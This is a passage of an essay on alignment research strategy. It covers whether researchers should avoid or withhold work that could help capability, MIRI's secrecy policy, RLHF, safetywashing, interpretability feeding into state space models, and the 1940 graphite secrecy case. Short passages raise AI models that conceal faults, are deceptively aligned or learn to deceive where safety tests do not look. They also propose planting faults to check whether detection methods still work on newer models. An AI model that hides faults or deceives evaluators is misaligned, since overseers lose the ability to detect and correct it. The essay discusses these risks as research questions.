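times as likely on the first view as on the second. If only 14 succeed, the evidence favours the second view by about 14 to 1. (These numbers assume that the measures are independent. Several results from one model usually rise or fall together, so the real evidence would be weaker.)

The reconstructions by Wang and colleagues would suit this purpose, because anyone can rerun them on a new model for between $0.54 and $47. The predictions should include where the new model will get worse as well as its average performance, since an average can hide a serious failure.

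Such a test would help show whether Christiano's and Millidge's hopes for the shorter gap are justified. It would do less to settle the dispute with Soares, because he also expects present models to keep doing well for now. Settling it would require someone who believes in the sharp left turn to name an ability in advance, such as carrying out a long research project alone, and say which alignment result should fail once a model has it. Soares has said he can't yet do this.

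Hidden failures need a different kind of prediction, because a model that conceals its faults would also score well. Researchers could train a fault into a new-generation model and predict whether detection methods developed on the previous generation will find it. They would then know the fault was there, however the model appeared to behave. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, so finding it would be only moderately reassuring, but missing it would be a clear warning that the methods no longer work on newer models.

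## What is lost by avoiding questions that bear on capability

To predict how the next generation of models will behave, researchers have to study the most capable systems closely, and what they learn may help somebody build a better one. A question is capability-relevant if its answer could help in this way. Some people who worry about AI avoid such questions, or keep the answers to themselves, because they don't want to bring dangerous systems closer. This may delay those systems, but it can also keep these people from learning things that alignment requires.

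### Why the questions overlap

People need to know how a system learns, forms concepts and generalises beyond its training, both to align it and to improve it. For example, safety researchers would know which training data to avoid if they had a full explanation of emergent misalignment. The same explanation would probably also help developers choose data that make useful skills spread from one subject to another.

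Alignment itself sometimes seems to require a capability. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022), a forum post, gives helpfulness as an example. A system rewarded for answers that look good to people may learn to give convincing answers instead of correct ones. A person who sincerely wants to help forms an idea of what the other person wants and aims at that. To do the same, a system would need to understand other minds well, which would also make it better at nearly everything that involves people, including manipulating them.

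The post's author had worked on AI strategy but gave it up because every conclusion depended on what advanced systems would look like, and nobody knew. Language models later gave alignment researchers something concrete to study and developers a commercial reason to care about honesty. OpenAI's InstructGPT made up answers when it didn't know them, and customers don't want to pay for that. The author suggests that capability research may therefore be good for alignment, especially if it happens now, while limited computing power keeps progress fairly slow.

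But most capability research doesn't try to find out how systems work. One reply to the post compared it to building a new engine and finding that it runs better than expected. The designer learns very little from this, and has to put thermometers and pressure sensors inside the engine to understand it. Someone else answered that you can't put sensors in an engine until you have one. Both points are fair, and together they are a reason to study existing models closely rather than build stronger ones.

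Another commenter posed a choice between two schedules. Alignment researchers could have ten years, but see the kind of system that matters only in the last two, or they could have six years and see it throughout. Suppose a year of research with such a system is worth $r$ years without one. The two schedules are then worth

$$8 + 2r \qquad \text{and} \qquad 6r$$

so the shorter one is better if $r$ is more than 2. People who think theory can make good progress without the systems will put $r$ near 1, and people who put experiment first will put it much higher. The choice is only real, however, if doing capability research now gives people longer with the relevant systems. If it just brings the dangerous system forward, one reply said, the effect is the same as putting all the alignment researchers to sleep for a few years.

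### Sorting research by its effects

If the questions overlap this much, researchers can't avoid helping capability just by working on "alignment". Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that "alignment" and "capability" describe AI systems well but research badly. Good research often connects distant subjects, so its effects are hard to predict. Physicists who studied how stars and planets move found laws that also apply to objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all life.

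Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard will see most current research as useless or harmful, while someone more optimistic will welcome much of it. A great deal of machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it only improves performance on some narrow task. Ngo calls this applications research.

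Ngo proposes classifying research by whether it deals with the worst a system might do or with its average performance, and by whether it tries to understand the system's cognition, meaning the processing that produces its behaviour, or just to engineer better behaviour. He defines alignment research as work that concentrates on worst cases and cognition, and capability research as work that concentrates on average performance and engineering. Everything else lies somewhere between.

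Ngo compares machine learning to psychology in the 1950s. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner thought scientists should study only what people and animals do, because nobody could observe their mental states. Noam Chomsky objected that learned responses couldn't explain how people understand sentences they have never heard, and psychologists eventually went back to studying the mind. Ngo expects studying networks' internal representations to be similarly useful.

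By this definition, ARC's attempt to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes is clearly alignment research. Learning mechanics is scientific but concerns average performance and the training process, so it falls in between. Ngo expects most research on optimisers to help people design better ones and to reveal less about the networks that training produces.

One reader preferred to define alignment research as research whose main goal is to make AI systems aligned. Ngo replied that you could then read all of a researcher's papers without knowing whether they were alignment research. Funders who used this definition might favour people who say the right things, and many great discoveries have come from people who were simply curious. The reader answered that he was advising researchers, and agreed that funders should judge the research itself. His definition works better for advising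 researchers, since people usually know their own goals better than they can predict the effects of their work.

A reviewer of Ngo's essay accepted that much research serves both purposes but pointed out an asymmetry. Rough methods that usually work are often enough to make a system more capable, but they are unlikely to be enough to align it. Suppose a system behaves acceptably on 99.9% of its tasks, which might make it an excellent product. If it has 1,000 independent tasks and a failure on any of them would be disastrous, its chance of getting through them all is

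$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

This is a good reason to be wary of imprecise methods that mainly improve average performance. But it doesn't justify avoiding every question that bears on capability, because the precise and robust theories the reviewer prefers may help capability too.

### Staying away from current systems

Researchers who avoid questions that bear on capability leave promising ones unasked, get less criticism from outsiders, and repeat work that others have already done. They may also come to know current AI systems less well than the people who build them.

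One researcher described how, while learning about deep learning, he kept having ideas for improving it. When he tried them, they usually failed, or somebody had already done them, or the problem turned out to be more complicated. He learned a lot from trying. He said that if he had been afraid to, he would have understood AI less well and worried more that a dangerous system was close, because all his untested ideas would still have looked like improvements.

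Someone replied that people can get much of this experience by reproducing published results and testing how robust they are. If they discover something that would make AI much more capable, they can leave it unpublished. This seems right for most beginners, and it suggests that they lose more by not trying things than by not publishing the results.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) extends the argument to whole careers. If people who worry about AI refuse to work on capability, the leading companies will have fewer staff who care about the danger and will probably hire fewer alignment researchers. Worried researchers who work elsewhere will have less computing power and less access to the best models, and the companies will be less likely to read their papers. Politicians may also stop listening. Public warnings about AI in 2023 were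 taken seriously partly because leading AI researchers signed them, and if everyone who is worried leaves the field, the remaining experts will say there is nothing to worry about.

In return, progress slows a little. The researcher with the untested ideas guessed that if a fifth of capability researchers left, progress would slow by only 5% to 10%. He reasoned that computing power drives about half of progress and that extra researchers bring diminishing returns. If research output grows as the square root of the number of researchers, for instance, the new rate of progress is

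$$0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.95$$

of the old one. That is a guess about a whole field. For one student deciding whether to do a doctorate, the effect would be far too small to measure, though so would the effect of most people's alignment research.

A long reply to the 2023 post accepted that these losses are real but recommended deciding case by case. It argued that if a researcher has a correct idea that people will need to build very capable AI, someone else will eventually publish it, so the researcher can keep thinking about it privately and discuss it openly only after that. The reply treats avoiding a question and withholding its answer as separate decisions, and MIRI had already built a policy on that distinction.

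### MIRI's decision not to publish

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Some of Soares's reasons were practical. Writing for outsiders takes time, and he doubted that they would get much from half-formed ideas.

He also thought MIRI's results might help capability, though he couldn't tell in advance whether they would. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower limits so that the user knows how large the error might be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's insights were like that, it should share them widely. Or they might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to how people discovered machine learning.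 An insight like that might take five or ten years to show its effects, and by then nobody could withdraw it.

The policy was also meant to let researchers think freely, without what Soares called "walls within their own heads". He wrote that many people at MIRI, including him, flinched away from new ideas until they had considered whether these might help capability. That took a lot of effort, so they often didn't have the ideas at all. He feared they were avoiding an area that might contain most of the insights they were looking for. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, people said they could think more freely and their discussions ranged further.

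MIRI adopted secrecy partly to encourage more questions that bear on capability. The evidence that it helped is weak. It consists of reports from people who knew what the retreats were for, and feeling freer doesn't show that they had better ideas. But the effect is plausible, and a fair criticism of the policy would take it into account.

Soares expected the other costs to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and evaluate researchers, outsiders would offer less useful criticism, and donors would have less to judge it by. Other people might also waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

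He admitted that one reason for secrecy would matter less if deep learning was already close to producing general AI, since MIRI's ideas would then have little time to affect capability. The most capable systems since 2018 have come from deep learning, so MIRI may have been guarding against a smaller danger than it feared. Nobody outside MIRI can check this without seeing its unpublished work.

### A year on a confidential project

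Thomas Kwa joined a small project at MIRI in September 2022 and described it a year later in an online conversation, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). The team first tried to characterise the sharp left turn and later studied idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. Soares advised them for about four hours a day during one week in six. The project shows how secrecy can work in practice, but it is only indirect evidence about the 2018 policy because it had its own rules on sharing.

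According to Kwa, Soares didn't tell the team most of his detailed ideas about how AI works, because they were too close to insights about capability. The team didn't pass on what he did tell them without his approval. They could share their own ideas, but the project's purpose was to learn to think as Soares did, so they couldn't easily say which ideas were their own. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long discussion about where each part had come from, which discouraged them from sharing at all.

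The team therefore received outside criticism late. When they finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at another organisation, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Millidge argues that tests catch errors before anyone builds on them. Critics can do the same for theoretical work, where there may be no experiment to run, but only if they can see the work.

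There was some duplication too. Kwa had hoped that Soares understood dangers that other alignment researchers were neglecting, but found that ARC was already thinking about them. His colleague Jeremy Gillen described how the team tried to design an agent that could learn about the world without changing what its goal meant. They patched one problem after another until they reached the questions behind MIRI's earlier work on logical induction. Gillen found this useful because it helped him understand why that work mattered. Secrecy can't explain this second case, since MIRI had published the work years before.

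Kwa concluded that the team had been too cautious. The team feared that their way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI, where it would speed up capability. He thought they had too little evidence for this. He also thought they were unlikely to make a breakthrough all at once, so they could have worked openly and become secretive only when they started getting impressive results. Working openly early on would have brought in criticism when they needed it most. But this approach wouldn't protect against an idea that looks harmless at first, which was MIRI's worry in 2018.

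Others on the team saw things differently. Gillen thought the secrecy was basically reasonable. He had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett was disappointed with the results but felt he understood the alignment problem much better. He thought the team had lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising. Vivek Hebbar was still excited about the direction he had found.

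Soares replied that he had been reluctant to give the project much of his time and had agreed to occasional meetings as a compromise. He later added that the agreement let Hebbar decide what to share, and that the rest of the team may not have known this. If so, people were more secretive than the rules required. Kwa also blamed inexperience, poor communication and a lack of concrete problems. He thought full access to Soares's ideas would probably have helped but wasn't sure it would have made the project succeed.

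MIRI's own account of its larger research effort leaves the role of secrecy equally unclear. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares explained that he had been most excited about an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that avoided gradient descent. He didn't know whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard or because the theory was wrong. He didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause. MIRI kept most of its work private and warned that what it published was unrepresentative.

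MIRI (2024) says it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. During its fundraiser at the end of 2025, an employee giving a personal view called the failed effort "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing. The same employee thought MIRI's earlier, mostly public work on agent foundations had been a great success, because many of its ideas had become part of how people discuss agency.

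This comparison is unfair to the secret work, which was more speculative and had less time. But it shows that secrecy can still do harm after a project ends. When public research fails, other people can look for the mistake and avoid repeating it, or reuse the parts that were sound. Because MIRI published so little of this work, outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right, and another group could spend years on the same idea.

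### Going ahead with human feedback

Other researchers accepted the risk of helping capability. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could train a system by repeatedly choosing the better of two short video clips of its behaviour. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. OpenAI later used the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, on language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

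Critics say safety researchers in this way helped turn an awkward text predictor into a hugely popular product, which attracted money and sped up the race to build more capable systems. This is the strongest example supporting Habryka's complaint that empirical alignment research had mostly improved capability.

Christiano defended the work in January 2023. He had never expected simple human feedback to be enough for very capable systems, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action and because a model might be deceptively aligned. But the more ambitious methods he wanted to study, such as having other AI systems help the human judges, also require a model to learn from expensive judgements. Before 2017, many researchers thought even the simple version was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. He worked on the simple version partly to get people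 working on those problems.

He also thought the effect on capability was small. Developers could have got much of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good conversations, and as human feedback became more valuable, somebody would have developed it anyway. Delay might even have made matters worse, because people would have underestimated what models could do, and progress would have been more abrupt once they found out.

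OpenAI's experiments give some support to both sides. Models that only imitated good answers did better than the original GPT-3, as Christiano's argument requires, but human feedback improved them further. However, the dispute is about investment and the pace of research, and the experiments measured only which answers people preferred. ChatGPT might have become popular even with slightly worse answers because it was free and easy to use, but there is no way to test this.

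If a rival would have released a similar product six months later, research on human feedback brought the commercial race forward by about six months. Losing those months could still be serious if they would have gone to good alignment work. But developments such as ChatGPT also made policymakers more willing to discuss human extinction, which is partly why MIRI turned to policy. So people who agree that this research sped up AI products can still disagree about whether it made the world less safe.

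The benefit to alignment is easier to identify. Gao and colleagues could study over-optimisation of a reward model because people had built systems that learn from reward models. Their results show how the method can fail, and researchers would have known much less about these failures if they had refused to develop the method.

### Measuring the overlap

Researchers can measure part of the overlap by asking whether more capable models also score better on safety tests. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) did this for dozens of language models in *Safetywashing*. They combined scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, weighting the tests so as to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then compared how this score and each safety test ranked the models, using the rank correlation

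$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. (This form assumes no ties.) If five models have the same order on both lists, the correlation is 1. If the top two change places, it is 0.9, and if the whole order is reversed, it is $-1$.

Scores on many safety tests correlated strongly with capability. For TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. Tests of moral knowledge had similar results. Scores on tests of bias and of resistance to manipulation by users correlated much less with capability. On a test of dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons, more capable models did worse because they knew more.

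The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often assess this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Take one model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are

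$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$$

A model can get a lower Brier score, which is better, just by knowing more, and so appear safer. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score followed capability very closely, while a measure of calibration alone did not. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in knowledge as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They recommend that safety research concentrate on goals that general improvements in capability don't already achieve.

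That is sensible advice for choosing a test, but a correlation can't show that a problem will go away as models become more capable. Truthfulness may improve with capability only up to a point, or a capable model may learn to deceive in ways the test doesn't cover. A correlation also can't show that capability caused the improvement, since companies with the best models may also do the most safety training.

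A low correlation doesn't show that research on a problem has no effect on capability, either. Developers use human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, and the same method makes the models more useful. Ren and colleagues compared finished models, but the dispute over avoiding these questions is about what the research would let people build next.

In later comparisons between generations, some newer models did worse on safety, which is further reason not to rely on greater capability to make models safer. To find out why they did worse, researchers will have to study how the newer models learn and reason, which is also what someone would study to make them more capable.

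## Theory that also helps to build more capable AI

A theory that explains why a network performs badly may also help developers improve it, as the theory behind μP did. Theory is dual-use when it can serve both safety and the building of more capable systems. People who worry about dual-use theory disagree about how often an explanation leads to a better system, how much that harms safety research, and whether secrecy would help.

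### From an explanation to a better system

An explanation can make AI systems in general more capable only after someone discovers what limits a system, engineers find a way around that limit, and other developers adopt the change.

Research on attention sinks quickly led to a practical improvement. In a transformer, attention lets each token collect information from earlier ones, using weights that add up to 1. When nothing in the earlier text is relevant to a token, the weights must still add up to 1, and much of the weight often goes to the very first token, which is then called an attention sink. Developers who saved memory by discarding the oldest tokens found that their models suddenly produced nonsense. In 2023 researchers traced the failure to the loss of those first tokens and fixed it by keeping about four of them along with the most recent text. In *Assessing skeptical views of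 interpretability research*, the linguist Christopher Potts credits the study of attention sinks and similar oddities with many fundamental improvements.

Most explanations of what a network does don't help build more capable AI, because they don't reveal anything an engineer could usefully change. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought interpretability could help capability by directly producing an improvement, giving someone else an idea for one, or speeding up experiments. For example, a developer who can see whether a network has learned a concept can adjust its training sooner. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, and of only two capability papers that cited interpretability as a main motivation.

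An improvement also has to work on larger models. Engineers have spent years tuning the transformer, and a new design that beats it at small scale often loses its lead at large scale. Participants in a later discussion could name only a few structural ideas that had lasted, including attention and residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer unchanged. Secrecy mostly affects the last stage, when other developers have to hear about the improvement, reproduce it, and decide that it is worth changing software and chips that suit the old design.

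The record so far is only mildly reassuring. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability had done little for capability because it was not yet good enough to be of much use to anyone. One researcher they consulted thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. Anyone who could do that could probably build much better models too. A commenter compared this to physics, where the same quantum mechanics applies to reactors and bombs. A few results may also account for most of the effect on capability, so publishing five minor findings without harm is little evidence about the risk of publishing a major one.

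### Induction heads and the search for a cheaper transformer

Both of those capability papers cited work on induction heads, which are circuits that continue repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" has appeared in a text and "Marie" appears again, the circuit predicts "Curie". It has two parts, in different layers. The first labels each token with the token before it, so "Curie" gets the label "Marie". When "Marie" appears again, the second part finds the token labeled "Marie", which is "Curie", and copies it. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic argued that these circuits account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

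Meanwhile, other researchers wanted a cheaper replacement for attention, which compares every token with every earlier one. For a text of $n$ tokens, its cost grows as $n^2$. State space models, which update a running summary as they read, can be trained at a cost that grows as $n \log n$. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{n^2}{n \log_2 n} = \frac{n}{\log_2 n}$$

or about 100 for a thousand tokens and 6,000 for a hundred thousand. (The real savings are smaller because the simpler operations of attention run very efficiently on existing chips.) But state space models were worse at language, and nobody was sure why.

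"Hungry Hungry Hippos" (December 2022), which introduced the state space model H3, used the work on induction heads to find out what earlier state space models lacked. It tested small models on artificial tasks, one of which was to recall what had followed a particular token earlier in a sequence. Attention solved this task perfectly, while an older state space model got only about a third of the answers right. The paper concluded that state space models were bad at remembering particular tokens and comparing them with later ones. H3 added a component that holds on to recent tokens and multiplications that make the comparison, and it solved the task too. On ordinary text, H3 was still slightly worse than a transformer until two attention layers were added back. Hyena, published in February 2023, developed the design further and matched transformers of modest size with about 20% less training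 computation.

A forum post, *Interpretability externalities case study*, presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical. One commenter objected that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models or persisted as models grew.

That was fair at the time but now looks premature. In December 2023, one of H3's designers helped to produce Mamba, which reuses part of H3's structure. Mamba's designers also tested it on an induction task. AI21 and Nvidia have since released large language models that combine Mamba layers with attention, and biologists have trained models of DNA on a descendant of Hyena. The leading companies don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use any of this work.

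It is unclear how much of this to credit to interpretability. Work on state space models began before anyone had described induction heads, and similar recall tests already existed. H3's designers mainly took from interpretability a good way to diagnose a weakness, and they might well have found that weakness anyway. The case shows that all the steps from explanation to use can happen within a few years, but not that interpretability made them happen much sooner.

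The commenters also disagreed about whether such findings help capability or alignment more. One thought interpretability was probably harmful overall, because capability is easier than alignment and far more people work on it, so any general insight will do more for capability. Another replied that the relative ease of capability work could favor alignment instead. If developers already know many ways to improve a model, one more adds little, but a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be extremely valuable. This reply is right about a finding that helps each side once, but it is less reassuring about one that removes an obstacle common to every way of improving models.

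The pessimist advised researchers to study models' values rather than their workings in general. He preferred work on activation additions, which change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal signals. His critics answered that narrow research can solve the problems it was designed for, but that people may need general understanding to discover new ones.

### Why equal progress could still lose time

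Soares argued in 2022 that publishing a result would usually do harm even if it advanced alignment as much as capability, or twice as much. He reasoned that alignment depends on serial work, whose steps must be done one after another, so adding people hardly shortens it.

His illustration supposes that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided among many people and finished in five years, while the other 100 consist of four separate problems, each of which takes 25 years however many people work on it. If $W$ is the work that can be divided, $n$ the number of people doing it and $S$ the length of the longest serial problem, alignment takes

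$$\max\left(S, \; \frac{W}{n}\right) = \max\left(25, \; \frac{900}{180}\right) = 25 \text{ years}$$

If alignment takes 25 years and dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is a year to spare. Suppose some research finishes all 900 years of the divisible work at once but brings dangerous AI forward by two years. Alignment would then be finished a year too late, because it would still take 25 years and only 24 would remain.

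Soares thinks that observing how current systems behave is fairly parallel work, because thousands of people can do it at once, but that finding the right concepts is more serial. He points to Einstein's general relativity, and to fields in which one generation built on slightly wrong concepts until the next knew enough to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, he thinks, adding money and talent late won't be enough.

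The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on how much of alignment is serial. Einstein needed eight years, not 25, and Soares admits that his own examples are partly impressions. The conclusion also depends on which work a result speeds up. A result that shortened the longest serial problem from 25 years to 22 and brought dangerous AI forward by two would gain alignment a year. Soares accepts something like this, since he is much more favourable to theoretical work on agency that might help capability than to most work on current systems. His argument therefore implies that some dual-use theory is among the safest research to pursue. He adds that unusual theory is less likely to speed up capability but could speed it up a great deal if it does, so researchers should be careful about publishing it.

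The usual objection is that progress on capability produces the systems that alignment researchers need to study. Soares replies that once such systems exist, there may be many researchers but few years. His reply addresses the hope that more researchers can make up for lost time, but not the view that having the systems shortens each step that must be done in sequence, by keeping theorists from spending years on the wrong concepts.

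Another critic cared more about the interval between when people understand roughly how general AI will work and when it becomes superintelligent. He guessed that each doubling of this interval was worth about 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future, and thought it might help to keep the systems people build close to the limit of what is possible, so that less progress comes as a surprise. Someone replied that, without advances in agent foundations, people would build superintelligence before they understood it, so the interval would not exist.

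Capability research has serial steps too. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they have to try changes and learn from the results. In AI research, the later computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a single run requires something like faster chips. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid duplicating one another's work.

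This weakens the contrast between the two kinds of research but doesn't remove it. Soares's argument depends on which side has the longer chain of steps that must be done one after another, and Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how far AI research can be divided. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much further they get in the same time. The same experiment on an alignment problem would show whether Soares is right about at least that problem.

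### The graphite measurements of 1940

The best-known attempt by scientists to withhold dangerous research began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard was urging British physicists in 1935 to share dangerous results only with trusted laboratories. They thought his ideas were unworkable and disliked his secrecy. Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard approached him in January 1939, soon after the discovery of fission.

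In March, groups in New York and Paris found that fission releases neutrons, which made a chain reaction conceivable. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would get copies. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr, with doubts. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They believed in open science, feared that others would publish first, and needed recognition to get funding. They also doubted that anyone could keep private copies out of Germany. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, says that open publication continued for about another year.

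By April 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Their low figure suggested that graphite would work. Szilard asked them not to publish it, and George Pegram, who oversaw the group, agreed. In January 1941, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg got a much higher figure for German graphite and concluded that carbon was unsuitable. Germany continued using heavy water, which was scarce, and never built a working reactor.

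In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject the common view that the secret mattered enormously because Fermi's result would have exposed Bothe's mistake. They studied the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements. Physicists in both countries had used the same wrong figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made their absorption figures about a fifth too high.

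| Graphite | Absorption as measured at the time (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Corrected impurity (as parts per million of boron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGS/AGX, United States | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for Fermi's reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | not applicable | 3.2 | 0 |

A millibarn measures the effective size of a nucleus as a target, so a larger number means more lost neutrons. A German calculation had put the limit at 7.8 millibarns, and even the corrected figure for Siemens graphite is barely below it. A reactor built from that graphite would have had to be impractically large. Boron was the main cause, and heating the graphite didn't remove it. American companies could use exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its imports of American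 petroleum coke in January 1940 and needed the coke it still had for making steel.

The secret was also less valuable than it looked. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted an absorption of 3 millibarns for pure carbon, the same value Fermi and Anderson measured. Park and colleagues think Fermi got that value largely because of experimental errors, and when the experiment was repeated in 1942 it gave 4.9 millibarns. Publishing Fermi's value would have given Bothe a strong reason to suspect impurities. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within a few months of Bothe's experiment, and the army knew about it when it reviewed the programme in February 1942.

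So the secret may have kept the Germans confused about graphite for about a year. That year could have mattered, since the German programme had better prospects in 1940 than in 1942, and a Siemens manager claimed after the war that a small amount of purer graphite had been available in 1940. But a reactor needed hundreds of tons. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* describes a broader explanation by the historian Mark Walker, that officials and scientists in Germany did not expect nuclear weapons to be ready in time for the war, so they never began anything like the Manhattan Project. Other historians dispute Walker's account, but if it is even partly right, publishing the number would have changed little.

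Testing an idea about AI design usually takes fewer scarce resources than building a nuclear reactor. A developer with enough chips can test a published architecture within weeks, so secrecy might delay AI more than it delayed the German reactor. But because such ideas are easier to test, a rival is also more likely to find them independently.

### What secrecy does to research

Secrecy also hindered the Germans. The army circulated reports only to people who supposedly needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's findings about boron. Fermi and Bothe burned graphite two weeks apart to measure what was in the ash, and both were misled because much of the boron had escaped. Szilard suspected this but couldn't persuade the manufacturer's physicist. In open research, one of the people who had guessed right would probably have convinced the others sooner.

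In 1989 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz generalised from this kind of drawback, arguing that countries that develop technology openly will do better in the long run than secretive ones. Outsiders can't point out the flaws in a secret project, and its members can't call on outside experts to settle their disagreements, so they tend to settle them in favour of whoever has power. Secrecy also hides waste, and it does the most damage to ambitious projects because they are likely to start in the wrong direction. Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy could work well briefly in an emergency, while people keep the habits they learned from working openly, which would explain the success of the Manhattan Project.

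Kantrowitz gave few examples, and the claim that secret organisations get steadily worse is doubtful. Private companies develop most of their products in secret without obvious decline. The American National Security Agency had been secretive for decades when it apparently discovered an important code-breaking method years before academics did. Secrecy could do a constant amount of harm that is sometimes worth accepting. But Kantrowitz's point about false starts applies strongly to alignment, where nobody knows which approach is right. MIRI's non-disclosure policy had drawbacks of this kind.

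### Whether to publish interpretability research

Hobbhahn and Chan found no general answer to whether researchers should publish such work. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and first sharing work that could do more to advance capabilities with only a few trusted people. Detecting a known concept inside a network or finding another circuit of a familiar kind seemed fairly safe to them, but fundamental insights that could change how people design or train networks seemed riskier.

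The people they consulted disagreed. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda thought the choice of project mattered much more than the decision to publish, and that newcomers worried far too much about their first projects. Another researcher, Stephen Casper, thought that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Soares wanted a large community that shared its findings internally and promised not to use them to make AI more capable. He didn't think interpretability was yet close to producing insights that would greatly improve capability, but he expected it to do so before it became good enough to save anyone.

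In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one argument for openness was that publishing should help interpretability relatively more than capability, because far fewer people work on it. Another was that software improves when thousands of users report faults and contribute small changes, so secrecy would do much more harm if interpretability depends on good tools than if it depends on one brilliant idea. The commenter who made this second argument would accept capability arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models easily. An opponent doubted that this would make the most capable systems understandable, because people can assemble well-understood parts into a system that nobody understands.

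Openness about AI research in 2025 and 2026 varies with the subject. Anthropic released tools for tracing circuits in language models in May 2025, and ARC published its theorem on random networks and opened part of the problem to a public contest. Companies are much less open about how they build their best models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some important papers on generative AI by six months, mainly to protect its commercial position. Such delays may slow the spread of capability, though safety was not the reason for them.

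As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a safety researcher finds something that others would find in six months anyway. Publishing it speeds up that line of capability research by six months at most, and overall progress by much less unless everything else was waiting for it. Let $c$ be the share of the six months by which dangerous systems arrive sooner, and $a$ the share of six months' alignment work that publication adds. In months, the loss and the gain are

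$$6c \qquad \text{and} \qquad 6a$$

If $c$ is 2% and $a$ is 5%, dangerous systems arrive about four days sooner and alignment gains about nine days of work, so publication looks worthwhile. Soares would object that everyone loses the four days, while most of the nine may be work that more people could have done later. If only a fifth of the gain shortens the serial steps that delay alignment, the gain is worth less than two days, and it is better not to publish.

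Delaying publication by three months halves both the loss and the gain, so it doesn't change which is larger. Delay helps only if the researcher uses the time, for instance to prepare a safeguard or to find out how much the result improves AI capabilities. Using the time this way can be valuable because nobody can take back a published idea.

Limited sharing could keep much of the benefit while giving capability researchers little, if the right people are in the group and nobody leaks. If each of 20 members has an independent 2% chance of passing the result on, the chance that it gets out is

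$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

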